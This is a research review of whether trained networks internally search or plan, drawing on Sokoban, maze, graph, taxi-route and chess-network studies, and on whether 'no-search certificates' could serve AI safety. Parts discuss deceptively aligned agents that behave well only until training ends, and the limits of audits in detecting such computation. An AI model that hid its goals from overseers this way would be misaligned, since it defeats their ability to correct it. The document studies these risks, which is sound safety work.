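*Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) calls this class of goals unnatural, and indeed few people would ask a robot to succeed at most seven times out of ten. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, answers part of this objection with simpler goals, which offer a choice between a number of successes in a row and a number of failures in a row. An optimal robot on the slippery floor would choose three successes in a row (34%) over one failure (30%), but one failure over four successes in a row (24%). These two choices are enough to place p between about 0.68 and 0.72.

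Cifuentes also extends the original theorem to agents that randomize and to environments that the agent observes only partly. The second extension is weaker than it sounds because its goals refer to hidden states, so an agent can achieve a goal without any sign that it has done so. If the goals concerned only what the agent observes, an agent could be optimal without encoding the underlying world.

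The theorem shows that a capable agent has a world model, but not that the agent searches. Richens and colleagues say they prove the model exists, "not its specific use (e.g. for planning)". In the slippery-floor example, a table with one stored turn for each value of r would reveal p just as well as a robot that worked out the odds. Altair's working hypothesis is that an agent consists of a world model, a planning module that proposes actions and predicts their outcomes, and a representation of values. The theorem guarantees only the world model, and only in the sense that an outsider can reconstruct it from the policy.

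*World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows that if the agent doesn't meet the regret bound in the real environment, a false model can fit its choices as well as the true one. An investigator therefore has to verify the agent's performance separately before trusting a model reconstructed from its choices.

Even with those limits, the theorem supports the ability view. A certificate of no search would not show that a system lacks the information needed for planning. Someone could extract the model from a certified system and give it to an ordinary search program, which could then plan for goals the system never had. Richens and colleagues see a benefit in this, because overseers could use the extracted model to check whether an agent's plans are safe.

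### Inputs no one has tested

The argument from equal outputs is valid, but its premise covers every input the systems will receive, and nobody can check all of those in advance. If a system passes all of a million randomly chosen tests, an investigator can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about three in a million inputs of the same kind. That still allows up to about 3,000 failures in a billion uses, and this bound does not apply to inputs of a different kind.

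Mechanism matters because it helps predict what a system will do on inputs no one has tried. For example, the grid table has no entry for a 6 by 6 board, but breadth-first search still finds a shortest route on one. A reader of the two programs would see this difference, which no test on 5 by 5 boards could show.

The discussion under *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* contains a general version of this reply. A finite table has answers for only finitely many inputs, and a language model can receive more different sentences than it could ever store. In such a domain, a table and a program that computes the function must eventually give different outputs. Knowing that a program has the structure of an agent therefore helps to predict its behavior in situations where nobody has observed it. *Agents are dangerous*, a page on agent foundations, gives a reason to look for search in particular, which is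 that only its world model limits what a general-purpose search can optimize. It also says that it is very unclear how far this holds for systems with only approximately that structure.

Changes in the environment cause the same difficulty. Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can be optimal for every goal in one environment without encoding which of two simultaneous variables causes the other. It may need that information once the environment changes. Of two agents with identical records, one could therefore cope with a change while the other fails. The deceptively aligned agent that Hubinger and colleagues describe is a more worrying case, since its training record looks just like a well-behaved agent's.

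According to this reply, harm comes through outputs, but mechanism is evidence about outputs that nobody has observed. The value of a no-search certificate then depends on how well the absence of search predicts behavior on new inputs. The commenter who doubted the importance of tables argued that which algorithm a program runs almost always matters more than whether it is a table, and that nearly all real programs mix tables with other computation. Similarly, the two-rule grid program and a policy with heuristics for almost every board both do no search, but they would behave very differently on new boards.

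## The view that search and heuristics cannot be cleanly separated

A third view is that an investigator often cannot decide what counts as search, because many programs meet only part of the definition and every rule for classifying them gives odd answers in some cases. The arguments for and against a no-search certificate both depend on being able to make this decision. Breadth-first search and the 5-billion-entry table are easy to classify, but a programmer can also solve the grid with algorithms that fall between them.

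### Four programs between breadth-first search and the table

The distance-spreading program works backwards from the goal. It writes 0 on the goal and a very large number on every other open cell. Then, in each round, all of those other cells update their numbers at once:

$$d_{k+1}(c) = 1 + \min_{c' \in N(c)} d_k(c')$$

Here d_k(c) is the number on cell c after k rounds, and N(c) is the set of open cells next to c. After 24 rounds, every cell that can reach the goal holds its true distance to the goal, because a shortest route never visits any of the 25 cells twice. The agent moves to the neighbor with the lowest number, and the program never stores a route.

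The single-line program simulates what would happen if the agent followed the two rules, going toward the goal and following the wall when blocked. If the simulated agent reaches the goal, the real agent makes the first move of that line. If the simulated agent starts going in circles, as it does on the board with the pocket, the real agent goes up instead. Going up is a correct first move on that board, but the program never checked where it leads.

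The route-refining program starts with a draft route that ignores the walls and bends the route when it hits one. On the same board, the first draft runs along row 3 and hits the wall in column 4. The next runs along row 2 and hits the wall in column 3. The last runs along row 1, hits nothing, and reaches the goal in seven moves.

The landmark program suits a building whose walls never move. Its programmer picks four landmark cells and stores the 12 shortest routes from each to every other. At run time, the program uses the two rules to reach the landmark nearest the agent, follows the stored route to the landmark nearest the goal, and uses the rules again for the last stretch. If all 25 cells were open and each were a landmark, the program would store 600 routes and would be just a table for that layout.

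| Program | Several candidates? | Predicts outcomes? | Scores them? | Picks one by comparing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-spreading | Single moves, but no routes | The cell each move leads to | Distance to the goal | Yes |
| Single-line | One line only | Yes, along that line | Success or failure | No, it accepts or rejects the line |
| Route-refining | Several drafts, one at a time | The cells each draft crosses | Whether it hits a wall | No, each draft replaces the last |
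| Landmark | Several landmarks, but one route | No | Distance to each landmark | It picks landmarks, not routes |

Small edits change these answers. If the single-line program simulates a second line whenever the first fails, it searches on only some boards. If the route-refining program keeps a new draft only when it hits fewer walls than the old one, it compares two candidates in each round. If the landmark program adds up the total distance for all 16 combinations of a first and a last landmark, it compares 16 routes. Each edit takes a few lines of code, and on many boards the agent would still make the same moves.

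Trained networks may well use algorithms like these. In *Searching for Search*, NicholasKees and janus (2022) discuss transformers, the type of network behind most language models. A transformer has no recurrence within a pass, so if it spread distances one round per layer, or stage of the pass, it would have to learn the same update rule 24 times. They also mention evidence that transformers tend to find a candidate answer in early layers and refine it in later ones, which resembles the route-refining program more than breadth-first search.

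### Definitions that are too narrow or too wide

NicholasKees and janus treat Monte Carlo tree search and A*, a route-finding algorithm guided by estimated distances, as clear cases of search. They say people disagree about whether natural selection and stochastic gradient descent, the usual training procedure for networks, count as search. A wider definition of optimization, as any computation that narrows many possibilities to a few, would include an image classifier, which reduces a huge range of possible pictures to one label. Image classifiers don't seem to be what people worry about.

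A definition of search that covers only comparisons between candidate moves or routes is too narrow. A chess player may look for threats first, because any good plan has to deal with them. A network that did this would compare threats, and an investigator who looked only for candidate moves would not notice. Likewise, a program that finds paths on a grid could compare the gaps in a wall before it considered any route.

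Rubi Hudson (2024), in *searching for searching for search*, tried to define search broadly enough to cover all such cases. The definition includes any process that generates a set of options (actions, outcomes or points in between) and keeps generating new sets until it ends with one action. One can describe even a thermostat as searching over the options "up" and "down", and Hudson concluded that the definition is too broad to help anyone find search in a network.

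Hudson proposes looking for the steps that make up a search, such as generating, evaluating, comparing, modifying and selecting options. These steps are easier to define than search itself, and they describe the grid programs better than a yes-or-no answer about whether they search. The route-refining program generates, evaluates and modifies options but doesn't compare them. The same computation can still fit several descriptions, since merging two options into one is equivalent to modifying one and eliminating the other.

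### Selection and control

In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski proposed dividing optimizers into two groups. A selection process can construct any option, get feedback on its quality and discard it, and only the final output matters. A control process acts on the actual situation and follows a single path, so every action counts and may change what it can do next. Breadth-first search is selection because it can explore a dead end without the agent entering it, whereas the two-rule program is control because the agent has to walk into the pocket.

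Controllers can still steer very well. Demski's main example is a heat-seeking missile, which might track its target with a simple world model and compute its steering from a formula, though Demski wasn't sure that real missiles work this way. Such a missile would not be an optimizer as Hubinger and colleagues define the term, because it never searches through options. A no-search certificate for it would be correct, but the missile would still hit its target. Many powerful systems combine selection and control. A chess engine is a controller, since every move in a game counts, but it chooses each move by selection.

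Demski tried several ways to make the distinction precise and found a problem with each:

- Selection might require perfect feedback on every option. But game-tree search relies on rough evaluations, and a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller.
- Selection might require that trying one option leaves the others unchanged. This is also true for a gambler who chooses among slot machines with fixed odds, which Demski considers control because each pull wins or loses real money.
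- Selection might be any process in which only the end result matters. Evolution is selection in Demski's sense, but it doesn't fit this description well.

Demski remained somewhat confused, and suggested that selection and control might be two ways of analyzing a system and not two kinds of system.

One of Hubinger's co-authors endorsed the distinction in the discussion and said their paper had concentrated on search because, on a very different input, a selector will still choose something that scores well on its objective, while a controller seems more likely to stop working. The co-author had fairly low confidence in this argument, because a controller might also behave coherently on a wide range of inputs. They would have preferred a distinction based purely on behavior, because behavior causes the harm, but the team hadn't found one.

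Demski applied the distinction to trained networks in 2020. A mesa-searcher searches internally for ways to achieve an objective. A mesa-controller is any network that steers effectively toward an objective, whether or not it searches. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021), Demski argues that mesa-searchers and mesa-controllers are equally concerning if they are equally effective, and describes a continuum of methods from brute-force search to look-up tables.

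A pricing problem illustrates such a continuum. Suppose a shop pays 10 dollars for each item and sells 90 − p items at a price of p dollars, so its profit is (p − 10)(90 − p). Brute force computes the profit at every whole-dollar price and picks the highest. Binary search starts at 45, where profit is rising, and discards everything lower. It then tries 67.50, where profit is falling, and discards everything higher. Repeating this narrows the range toward 50. Calculus sets the slope of the profit, 100 − 2p, to zero and gives 50 without trying any price. A lookup table already stores 50 as the answer. Demski sees no obvious place to divide such a continuum and proposes to include all of it when guarding against misaligned networks.

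Richard Ngo objected that this proposal would make every highly competent policy a mesa-controller. Demski responded by excluding policies that are totally myopic, such as one that answers questions without steering the world in any direction, but was not sure how to define "totally myopic".

The calculus method is also a problem for the argument that deception depends on comparing plans. A network that used such a method could keep its goal separate from its knowledge of the world and combine the two to choose an action, without comparing any options. Demski considers this separation a critical ingredient of deceptive alignment, because training can then improve the network's knowledge while its goal stays wrong. A penalty on computing time might not remove such a network either, since it uses no time on search. Demski therefore suggests that looking for an explicitly represented goal might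 be more useful than looking for search.

### Whether search begins at a turning point

Jenner and colleagues' chess results led to a dispute about whether there is a boundary between search and heuristics at all. In *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?*, a 2024 exchange, LessWrong forum user p.b. argued that a network could get the same results by recognizing patterns that span several moves. It might learn that a certain knight sacrifice usually leads to checkmate by a rook. It would then need examples to learn the exceptions, such as positions where a bishop can drop back and block the rook. A network with a general look-ahead algorithm would find the block by going through the moves, even if it had never seen that exception.

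Jenner replied that a network can generalize by degrees, with no sharp boundary between memorizing one case and running a fully general algorithm. The network might recognize the block only on one square, or along one file, or against any checkmate by a rook, or against bishops as well.

p.b. answered that the argument didn't need one, and proposed a thought experiment. Train a network to predict both the best move and whether the position is a forced checkmate. For one type of combination, remove the examples from the checkmate training but leave them in the move training. A network that looks ahead could play through its own predicted moves and recognize the checkmate at the end, while one that relies on patterns could not. p.b. expected it to fail nearly every time. Jenner thought that the result would depend on how narrow the type was and how much computation the two predictions shared,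 so even a success might not settle the matter.

In a later discussion, p.b. argued that a network that learns to search should reach a turning point in training where it starts to replace stored knowledge with an algorithm, because pattern recognition improves by storing more knowledge while a search algorithm needs less. p.b. pointed to grokking, in which a network trained on a toy task first memorizes its examples and later generalizes, and thought that no such change had happened in Leela's network. On Jenner's spectrum, which runs from a look-up table to brute-force tree search with no heuristics, the amount of stored knowledge falls as soon as one moves away from the table, so no particular point stands out as the turning point.

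If p.b. is right, an investigator could watch for the turning point during training, perhaps by repeatedly testing the network on combinations missing from its data. A certificate could then state that the network had not reached it. If Jenner is right, the certificate needs a threshold, such as the number of lines the network compares, and networks just above and just below it may behave almost identically.

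Jenner and p.b. could both be right, because Jenner was describing a range of possible algorithms and did not expect training to pass through them in order. The grid programs fit that range, but a training run could still jump from one part of it to another. They disagreed less about Leela than about the concept. Jenner guessed that most of the network's weights store knowledge and patterns, which would put Leela below p.b.'s turning point.

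### Whether vagueness makes the question empty

It can be meaningful to ask whether a network searches even if nobody can say exactly where search begins. Breadth-first search is clearly search, and the table clearly is not. Day and night also have no exact boundary, but we can still tell noon from midnight.

An investigator can also make a certificate more precise, though narrower, by naming the algorithm it excludes instead of using the word "search". For instance, they might certify that a network contains no process that represents two or more routes and uses their lengths to choose between them. This would exclude breadth-first search and the version of the landmark program that compares 16 routes. It would not exclude the distance-spreading program, which represents no routes, so an investigator worried about that method would have to name it separately. Hudson thinks looking for one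 specific algorithm is worth a try, but warns that a network's version of search may not resemble any process people would think of.

What a certificate excludes should depend on the danger. In the 2024 interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Daniel Filan suggested that different search-like algorithms might raise different safety concerns. Jenner agreed, and said that his team had chosen its definition of look-ahead mainly by what the team could show, not by thinking through the threats. For a certificate, an investigator would have to start with a threat, such as an agent that behaves well only until training ends, and then work out which computations could produce it, including some that might not be search.

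### Where the three views part

- Whether trained networks search. People who want a no-search certificate need a definite answer for each network. Those who care only about ability do not, and those who doubt the boundary think that the answer depends on the algorithm in question. For example, *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (2025) reports evidence that Leela's network considers several sequences of moves, but this alone does not make the process a general algorithm in p.b.'s sense.
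- How much ability fits in a system without search. The case for certificates is weak if learned rules, stored routes and direct formulas can cover most of what a planner does.
- Which dangers carry over. Millidge expects an amortized policy to stay close to its data, while Demski thinks that a network could pursue the wrong goal, and even deceive, without searching.
- Where the system's boundary lies. A certificate may cover only one forward pass, while the ability view always applies to the whole system, including any script that calls the model.
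- Whether anyone can certify a limit on ability instead. *Clarifying mesa-optimization* singles out long-term planning as the ability that most increases the chance of a bad outcome from mesa-optimization, which makes it a natural candidate for a limit. Such a certificate would not need a definition of search, but it would still need evidence about untested inputs.

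## Does training on planning tasks produce search? Sokoban and mazes

Sokoban is a puzzle that seems to require search. The player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push into a corner can make the level unsolvable long before that becomes obvious. Someone who always pushes the nearest box toward the nearest target will get stuck on many levels.

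Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on up to 900,000 Sokoban levels, each with four boxes on a 10 by 10 grid. The agent earned 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every move. The training was model-free, meaning the researchers used the rewards to adjust the network's weights and supplied neither a simulator of the game nor a planning algorithm.

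The network's internal state is a stack of grids of numbers, called channels, that line up with the squares of the board. Small filters called kernels update each square from the squares around it, with the same weights everywhere on the board. The network has three such layers and runs through them three times before each move. It keeps its state between moves, so a plan can develop over many moves.

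Guez and colleagues judged planning by behavior. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar situations, learn from little data, and do better with more time to think. After a billion steps of training, their network solved 99% of the test levels, while ATreeC, a network with a built-in tree-shaped planning step, solved 57%. Their network's performance fell by only 3.5% on levels with seven boxes. On medium-difficulty levels, it solved about 5% more when the researchers made it do nothing for up to ten steps at the start, so that it processed the first board repeatedly.

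The gain from thinking time is the most relevant of these results because a look-up table would not benefit from extra time. Extra time would help a breadth-first search that had previously run out of time, but it would also help the route-refining program, which never compares two drafts. So the gain is good evidence that the network computes in steps, but weak evidence that it searches.

### Pacing

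In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a copy of the network with 1.29 million weights. Giving it six thinking steps at the start raised its success rate by 4.7 percentage points. On levels that the agent solved only with this extra time, without it the agent put its first box on a target about four steps too early.

The copy also gained extra time to compute by sometimes walking in a circle without touching a box, although every step reduced its score by 0.1 points. Taufeeque and colleagues counted 13,702 of these cycles on medium levels, most of them in the first five moves. They used probes to read the network's plan from its activations, and found that the plan's accuracy rose by 0.96 percentage points per step during cycles and by 0.60 at comparable moments outside them.

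In *Pacing Outside the Box*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested whether the agent walks in circles by accident or to gain time to compute. Six extra thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. When the agent instead got as many thinking steps as the coming cycle would have lasted, 82% of cycles disappeared. The researchers also retrained the network with a waiting action that carried a smaller penalty than a move. The smaller this penalty was, the more the agent waited, while the total time it spent on waiting and cycles stayed about the same. So most of the cycles do seem to give the agent more time to compute.

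The same study found no evidence of search, but Taufeeque and colleagues had low confidence in this result. A probe for the value of each plan failed, and the thinking time a level needed did not track the number of positions A* examined to solve it.

### Reading and changing the plan

Bush and colleagues had more success finding signs of search. They used probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which a box would next leave it and the direction from which the agent would next step onto it. Each probe used only the 32 numbers that one layer holds for that square. When drawn on the board as arrows, the predictions formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers gave the agent five thinking steps, the predictions of what it went on to do became steadily more accurate.

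To check that the agent uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels where the agent could take a short or a long route, and 200 where a box could. They changed the activations so that the squares on the short route encoded "never" and the first square of the long route encoded the direction of that route. In the first set, the agent then solved the level by taking the long route in 90 to 99% of cases, depending on the layer they changed. In the second, it solved the level by pushing the box along the long route in 56 to 81% of cases. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 28 to 34% of cases for the agent's route and 4 to 32% for the box's.

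These were simple, purpose-built levels. On hard standard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues could redirect a box as intended 49% of the time. The figure rose to 82.5% when they counted success in any of the other three directions and excluded pushes that would obviously trap the box. The plan clearly affects behavior, but it is harder to redirect where a wrong move has serious consequences.

The signs of search come from watching the arrows appear. Chains of arrows grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time. In some levels, a chain first followed the obvious route and met an obstacle, and then a longer chain replaced it. Bush and colleagues thought this strongly resembled bidirectional search, in which an algorithm works from both ends until the two halves meet, but they based this on examples they describe as qualitative. The interventions show that the agent follows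 its plan, but not that it found the plan by searching.

### How the network builds a plan

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced the process through the weights of the 2024 network. They found that individual channels hold the plan, so researchers can read it without a probe. Each of these path channels mostly represents one direction of movement, though some combine several. For example, a high value on a square in a "box right" channel means that a box on that square will move right.

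The network has 96 channels, and 59 of them are path channels. When the researchers erased what the path channels had carried over from the previous move, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered the solve rate by 10.5%, while doing it to a random 37 of the path channels lowered it by 41.3%.

The network builds and uses a plan roughly as follows:

1. Kernels that read the board put positive values in the path channels next to boxes, targets and the agent. These are the beginnings of paths.
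2. Extension kernels copy each value to the next square in the channel's direction. Some extend paths forward from the boxes, and others extend them backward from the targets. Turn kernels pass the value to a channel for a different direction, but their weights are smaller, so paths tend to go straight while they can.
3. Walls and other boundaries contribute negative values, which keep a path from extending through them.
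4. If a path runs into an obstacle, the extension kernels carry the negative value back along it and erase its last few squares. An alternative branch can then grow.
5. Where two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other and the stronger one survives. The researchers call this a winner-takes-all mechanism.
6. Further channels pick out the next move at the agent's square and pass it to the output.

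In one 20 by 20 level, the network erased a bad branch from its plan. A path grew backward from the target to a junction, where it could go up or turn. It went up, because straight extensions are stronger, then hit a wall, turned, and hit a second wall. The negative value from the second wall weakened the path, starting at the wall and moving back toward the junction, and the other branch grew until it met the path from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the second wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. They repeated this intervention on moves from 512 levels, and it kept the bad branch from being erased 85% of the time in the channels for distant moves and 49% of the time in the channels for the next ten moves or so.

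The separate channels for distant moves also let the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square at different times and in different directions. It keeps the later move in a long-term channel, where the winner-takes-all mechanism does not suppress it, and transfers it to a short-term channel once the earlier move is over.

The method works only over a limited range. The kernels work on a board of any size, so the researchers could run the network on larger levels after replacing its final layers with a simpler readout. On a 40 by 40 level, the values faded as the path grew, and the plan could not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares. On levels with one long zigzag corridor, the 2024 network succeeded up to 15 by 15 and failed from 16 by 16 onwards, however long it ran. Multiplying the weights that maintain and extend plans by 1.2 raised the limit to 25 by 25. Larger multipliers could leave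 the plan stuck on a wrong path and make the values elsewhere chaotic. Breadth-first search needs more time and memory on a larger board, but its partial routes don't fade.

### Does this count as search?

The network generates several candidates. On a level with two equally good routes for a box, both were visible in the path channels at the start. The candidates are often fragments of routes, and the network extends many of them at once.

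The network also predicts outcomes, at least in part. The extension kernels encode where each push takes a box, and the negative values rule out pushes into walls. Taufeeque and colleagues call this a partial transition model.

Scoring is the least clear part. The strength of a path's values works as a score, since obstacles lower it and a connection to a target raises it. But it doesn't measure the path's length, even though the penalty per move favors shorter paths. The researchers showed this by planting two unfinished paths in the network's state, with total lengths of 13 and 7. When both were two squares short of the target, the network chose the longer path. When the longer path was three squares short and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. In ordinary play, the network usually chooses short paths because they connect first.

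Finally, the winner-takes-all mechanism selects one route. In the level with two equal routes, the one with slightly stronger activation suppressed the other within two moves. When the researchers removed the kernels that connect the competing channels, both routes stayed active.

All four parts are therefore present in some form, and it seems fair to say that this network searches. Its search is more like the distance-spreading program's than like that of a chess engine that scores complete lines of play, because it makes its comparisons on individual squares. A narrow certificate of no search could still be true of it. Someone could argue that the network contains no process that "represents two or more routes and uses their lengths to choose between them", because the choice depends on which route connects first.

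Taufeeque and colleagues go further and call the network a mesa-optimizer, with a learned value function that differs harmlessly from the reward. They have weaker evidence for this than for search. They write that they "believe" the path values bear similarities to a value function, but the values could also be described as a record of which paths connect. Their account of the algorithm also doesn't explain when the agent switches from one box to another, or why moving the agent by one square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. The network probably still uses some heuristics alongside search.

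The main structures also appeared in four more networks trained from different random starting weights, so they aren't a fluke of one training run. The winner-takes-all pattern appeared within the first 19 million of 2 billion training steps, but the weights kept growing long afterwards. The measure of this pattern reaches its maximum as soon as the weights have the right signs, however small they are, so the pattern's early appearance may not be the turning point that p.b. expected.

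### What a certifier would have concluded about the Sokoban network

In 2019, a certifier would have had only behavioral evidence, which could not exclude search. A certifier might have been tempted to exclude it in 2024, when Taufeeque and colleagues probed the network for a separate value for each plan and found none. A certificate based on that result would have been wrong by the definition used here, because the network used the strength of each plan as its score and did not need a separate value.

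*Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) is a rare test of how easily investigators miss features of a network's planning. AI agents were given a trained Sokoban network and asked whether it forms plans and how these guide its behavior. They had no web access and did not see the results that Bush and colleagues had published. A system called Station, in which several agents choose their own lines of research, recovered 75.8% of those findings on average over three runs, but it missed the finding that the network plans from both ends. The other systems recovered between 6 and 19%.

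The agents did best at showing which future moves the network represents and worse at explaining how the plans arise. A certificate of no search depends on that explanation. Even when investigators are good at finding plans, their method may therefore have a low probability d of detecting search, so a certifier should estimate d separately.

### Path merging in graphs

A Sokoban network can continue its plan from one move to the next, but a transformer has only a fixed number of layers in each pass, which makes it a harder test of whether search can form. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov and colleagues (2024) gave small transformers a list of one-way connections between numbered points, or vertices, along with a start and a goal. The network had to name the next vertex on a path to the goal. The researchers measured difficulty by lookahead, the number of steps the network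 must search from the start to find the goal.

The training data made a large difference. In randomly generated graphs, the goal is usually only one or two steps away, and a network trained on them did badly on longer lookaheads. The researchers then generated graphs with an even spread of lookaheads, designed so that simple heuristics would not work. A six-layer network trained on these was almost perfect on every kind of graph they tested.

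The network had learned a method called path merging. For each vertex, it keeps a set of vertices reachable from that vertex, and each layer merges sets that overlap. Take a chain from A to I in which each vertex leads to the next. A's set first contains B, and B's contains C. One merge extends A's set to C, two steps away. C's set now includes E, so the next merge extends A's set to E, and a third extends it to I. Three merges cover eight steps, and in the best case each further layer doubles the distance.

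To identify the algorithm, Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights, which control how much information one token's position takes from another, and noted which changes damaged the answer. They then altered the input to see what information each important operation relied on. They reconstructed the computation behind the answers to 2,000 problems, and path merging explained almost all of them. They did not find path merging when they applied the same analysis to an untrained network, which is a useful check against false positives. Many merges did not use the largest sets available, which explains why a network trained on lookaheads up to 12 could also solve problems with lookaheads of 13 and 14 but nothing longer.

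Path merging fits the definition of search quite well. The candidates are the vertices next to the start, each candidate's set contains the vertices it can lead to, and a candidate scores well if its set includes the goal. The network never has to list a complete route, so a certifier who looked only for several routes represented at the same time would miss this search, just as they would miss the one in the distance-spreading program.

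With eight layers and a fixed width, the share of training runs that learned the task fell toward zero as the graphs grew. Larger networks did not learn it more reliably on graphs of 31 vertices. If each layer doubles the distance searched, eight layers can cover 256 steps, far more than any path through 31 vertices needs, so the networks had enough layers to run the algorithm and the difficulty was in learning it. Training the networks to continue a search one written step at a time did not remove the difficulty either. These were small networks with standard training, and Saparov and colleagues allow that much larger ones, or training that moves from easy graphs to hard ones, might do better.

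In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) give a more exact account of when a network learns an algorithm rather than a heuristic. The network had to decide which vertices in a graph are connected by a path. They proved that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this if the graph's diameter, the longest of the shortest routes between its vertices, is at most 3^L. Training graphs within this limit push the network toward the exact algorithm, while graphs beyond it push the network toward a heuristic based on how many connections each vertex has. In experiments, standard transformers also learned the exact algorithm when the training graphs were within the limit.

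A certifier would have to refuse a no-search certificate for Saparov and colleagues' successful networks. It is unclear whether the failed networks search, because their poor accuracy could come from heuristics or from a search that stops too early. To find out which, an investigator could reconstruct the failed networks' computation and count the merges, or test the networks on graphs where a dead end has many connections and the correct route has few. A network that relies on the number of connections should go wrong on these graphs even when the goal is close, while one that merges too few sets should fail only when the goal is far away.

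### Mazes in which the whole route appears at once

Mazes are graphs too. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which transformers trained on mazes formed internal maps of the connections between cells. At least one of these studies found that the map affected the network's answers, but a map alone is not evidence of search.

*TACIT* (2026) studies a transformer that produces the solution to a maze over a series of timesteps. In all 20 mazes tested, the beginning, middle and end of the route appeared at the same timestep, which might seem to be evidence against search. The paper contrasts this result with algorithms such as breadth-first search, which explore outward from the start, and concludes that the network works out the solution as a whole.

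The result is evidence against the idea that the network draws the route as it explores, square by square from the entrance. It is much weaker evidence against search in general, because breadth-first search also shows nothing until it has found the goal if the programmer prints only the finished route, and path merging works on every part of the graph at once. A certifier should not treat the timing of the output as evidence about the computation before it. Patching would be more informative. An investigator could block one corridor in the network's internal map just before the route appears and check whether the network already had a second route to replace it.

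Frontier language models also solve mazes with high accuracy, but *From Pixels to BFS* (2026) found that they do so by writing out a search in text.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A network can also seem to plan well until something forces it off its route. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions between points in Manhattan, whose street map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Different networks learned from shortest routes, slightly altered shortest routes, or random walks. Nearly 100% of the turns they predicted were legal, and they usually found the shortest route between two intersections.

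Legal turns are weaker evidence than they seem. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which players drop disks into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks a column at random, without using the state of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because columns are rarely full.

The researchers therefore tested longer sequences. If two routes end at the same intersection, every legal continuation of one is also a legal continuation of the other, but the networks often treated such routes differently. When the researchers reconstructed a street map to fit the networks' outputs, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers above other streets. The networks also performed much worse when the researchers added detours. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the map.

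Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (*World Modeling in Transformers*, 2026) examined the activations of the largest network trained on random walks and came to a different conclusion. They could read the taxi's current intersection from the activations with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. A probe for the streets correctly predicted the next intersection for 89.2% of legal moves from intersections that were not in its training data. They also edited the network's representation of the taxi's position to a different intersection one move from the goal. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the network chose the right move from the new position in more than half of the trials.

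The detours caused trouble because the network packs thousands of intersections into a small part of its internal state, where their representations overlap. Late in a long ride, when the goal is still far away, the signal for the true position weakens, and the representation of a different intersection can become stronger. The network then makes a move that would be legal at that other intersection. In the detour test, a program replaced the network's choice three quarters of the time with the legal turn that the network rated least likely, which tends to leave the taxi far from its goal late in a long ride.

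To test whether bad localization explained the failures, Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move. The share of rides that reached their goal despite detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. Bad localization therefore accounts for some of the failures, but probably not all of them, since 28% of rides still failed.

Their explanation also does not overturn Vafa and colleagues' verdict on the networks trained on shortest routes. In these networks, only 13 to 17% of intersections could be read reliably, and almost no rides with detours succeeded, so the verdict still looks about right.

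A certificate of no search would depend on how the random-walk network chooses among legal turns. Beckmann and colleagues found that it has a "goal compass", a representation of the direction from the taxi to its destination. When they set the compass to a chosen direction, the taxi went that way. When they removed it, the turns stayed legal but the taxi rarely reached distant goals. This mechanism is close to the grid program's rule of going toward the goal, combined with good knowledge of which moves are possible, and it doesn't require comparing routes.

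In 2024, a certifier might have certified that this network does not search because its map seemed incoherent. That reason was wrong, because the network does have a map. The compass is a better reason, but Beckmann and colleagues did not test whether the network also compares routes, so the verdict should be "search not established".

Researchers could settle this by testing the network on trips where the turn toward the goal leads into a long detour, for instance because of one-way streets. If the network still turns toward the goal, the compass is enough to explain its choice. If it reliably turns away first, something else must be guiding it, and an investigator could look for the intersections of two alternative routes and suppress both together. The same trips would be an even better test of the networks trained on shortest routes, which usually find the best way through a city that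 they seem to represent badly.

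## Does a chess network look ahead or recognize patterns?

The maze and Sokoban networks learned tasks that one simple algorithm can solve. Strong chess players both calculate and recognize many familiar patterns, and it is hard to tell how much a network relies on each. Most of the research uses the Leela Chess Zero network without the engine's tree search, so it gets one forward pass per position.

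The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares, and each layer has 24 attention heads, which move information between squares. The policy output gives every legal move a probability, and the value output, which shares the same layers, estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. A move's score depends only on the final activations of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on, so researchers had a good idea where to look for information about moves.

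Leela trains on games it plays against itself using tree search. Its policy output learns to predict how often the search visited each move, and its value output learns to predict the result of the game (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, 2025). *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) points out that a network trained this way only imitates recorded search statistics. The network is therefore an amortized policy, but that doesn't settle whether it also looks ahead or searches when it runs.

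### Signs of look-ahead in a single pass

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved and a much weaker network, with 390,000 weights, did not. They required the weak network to assign at most 10% probability to each of the winning player's moves, and Leela to assign each at least 50%. The weak network also had to assign the opponent's reply at least 50%, so that there was one clearly expected line of play. This selection favors sacrifices. The opponent moves to the square where the player's piece has just landed, usually capturing it, in 83% of the remaining puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones.

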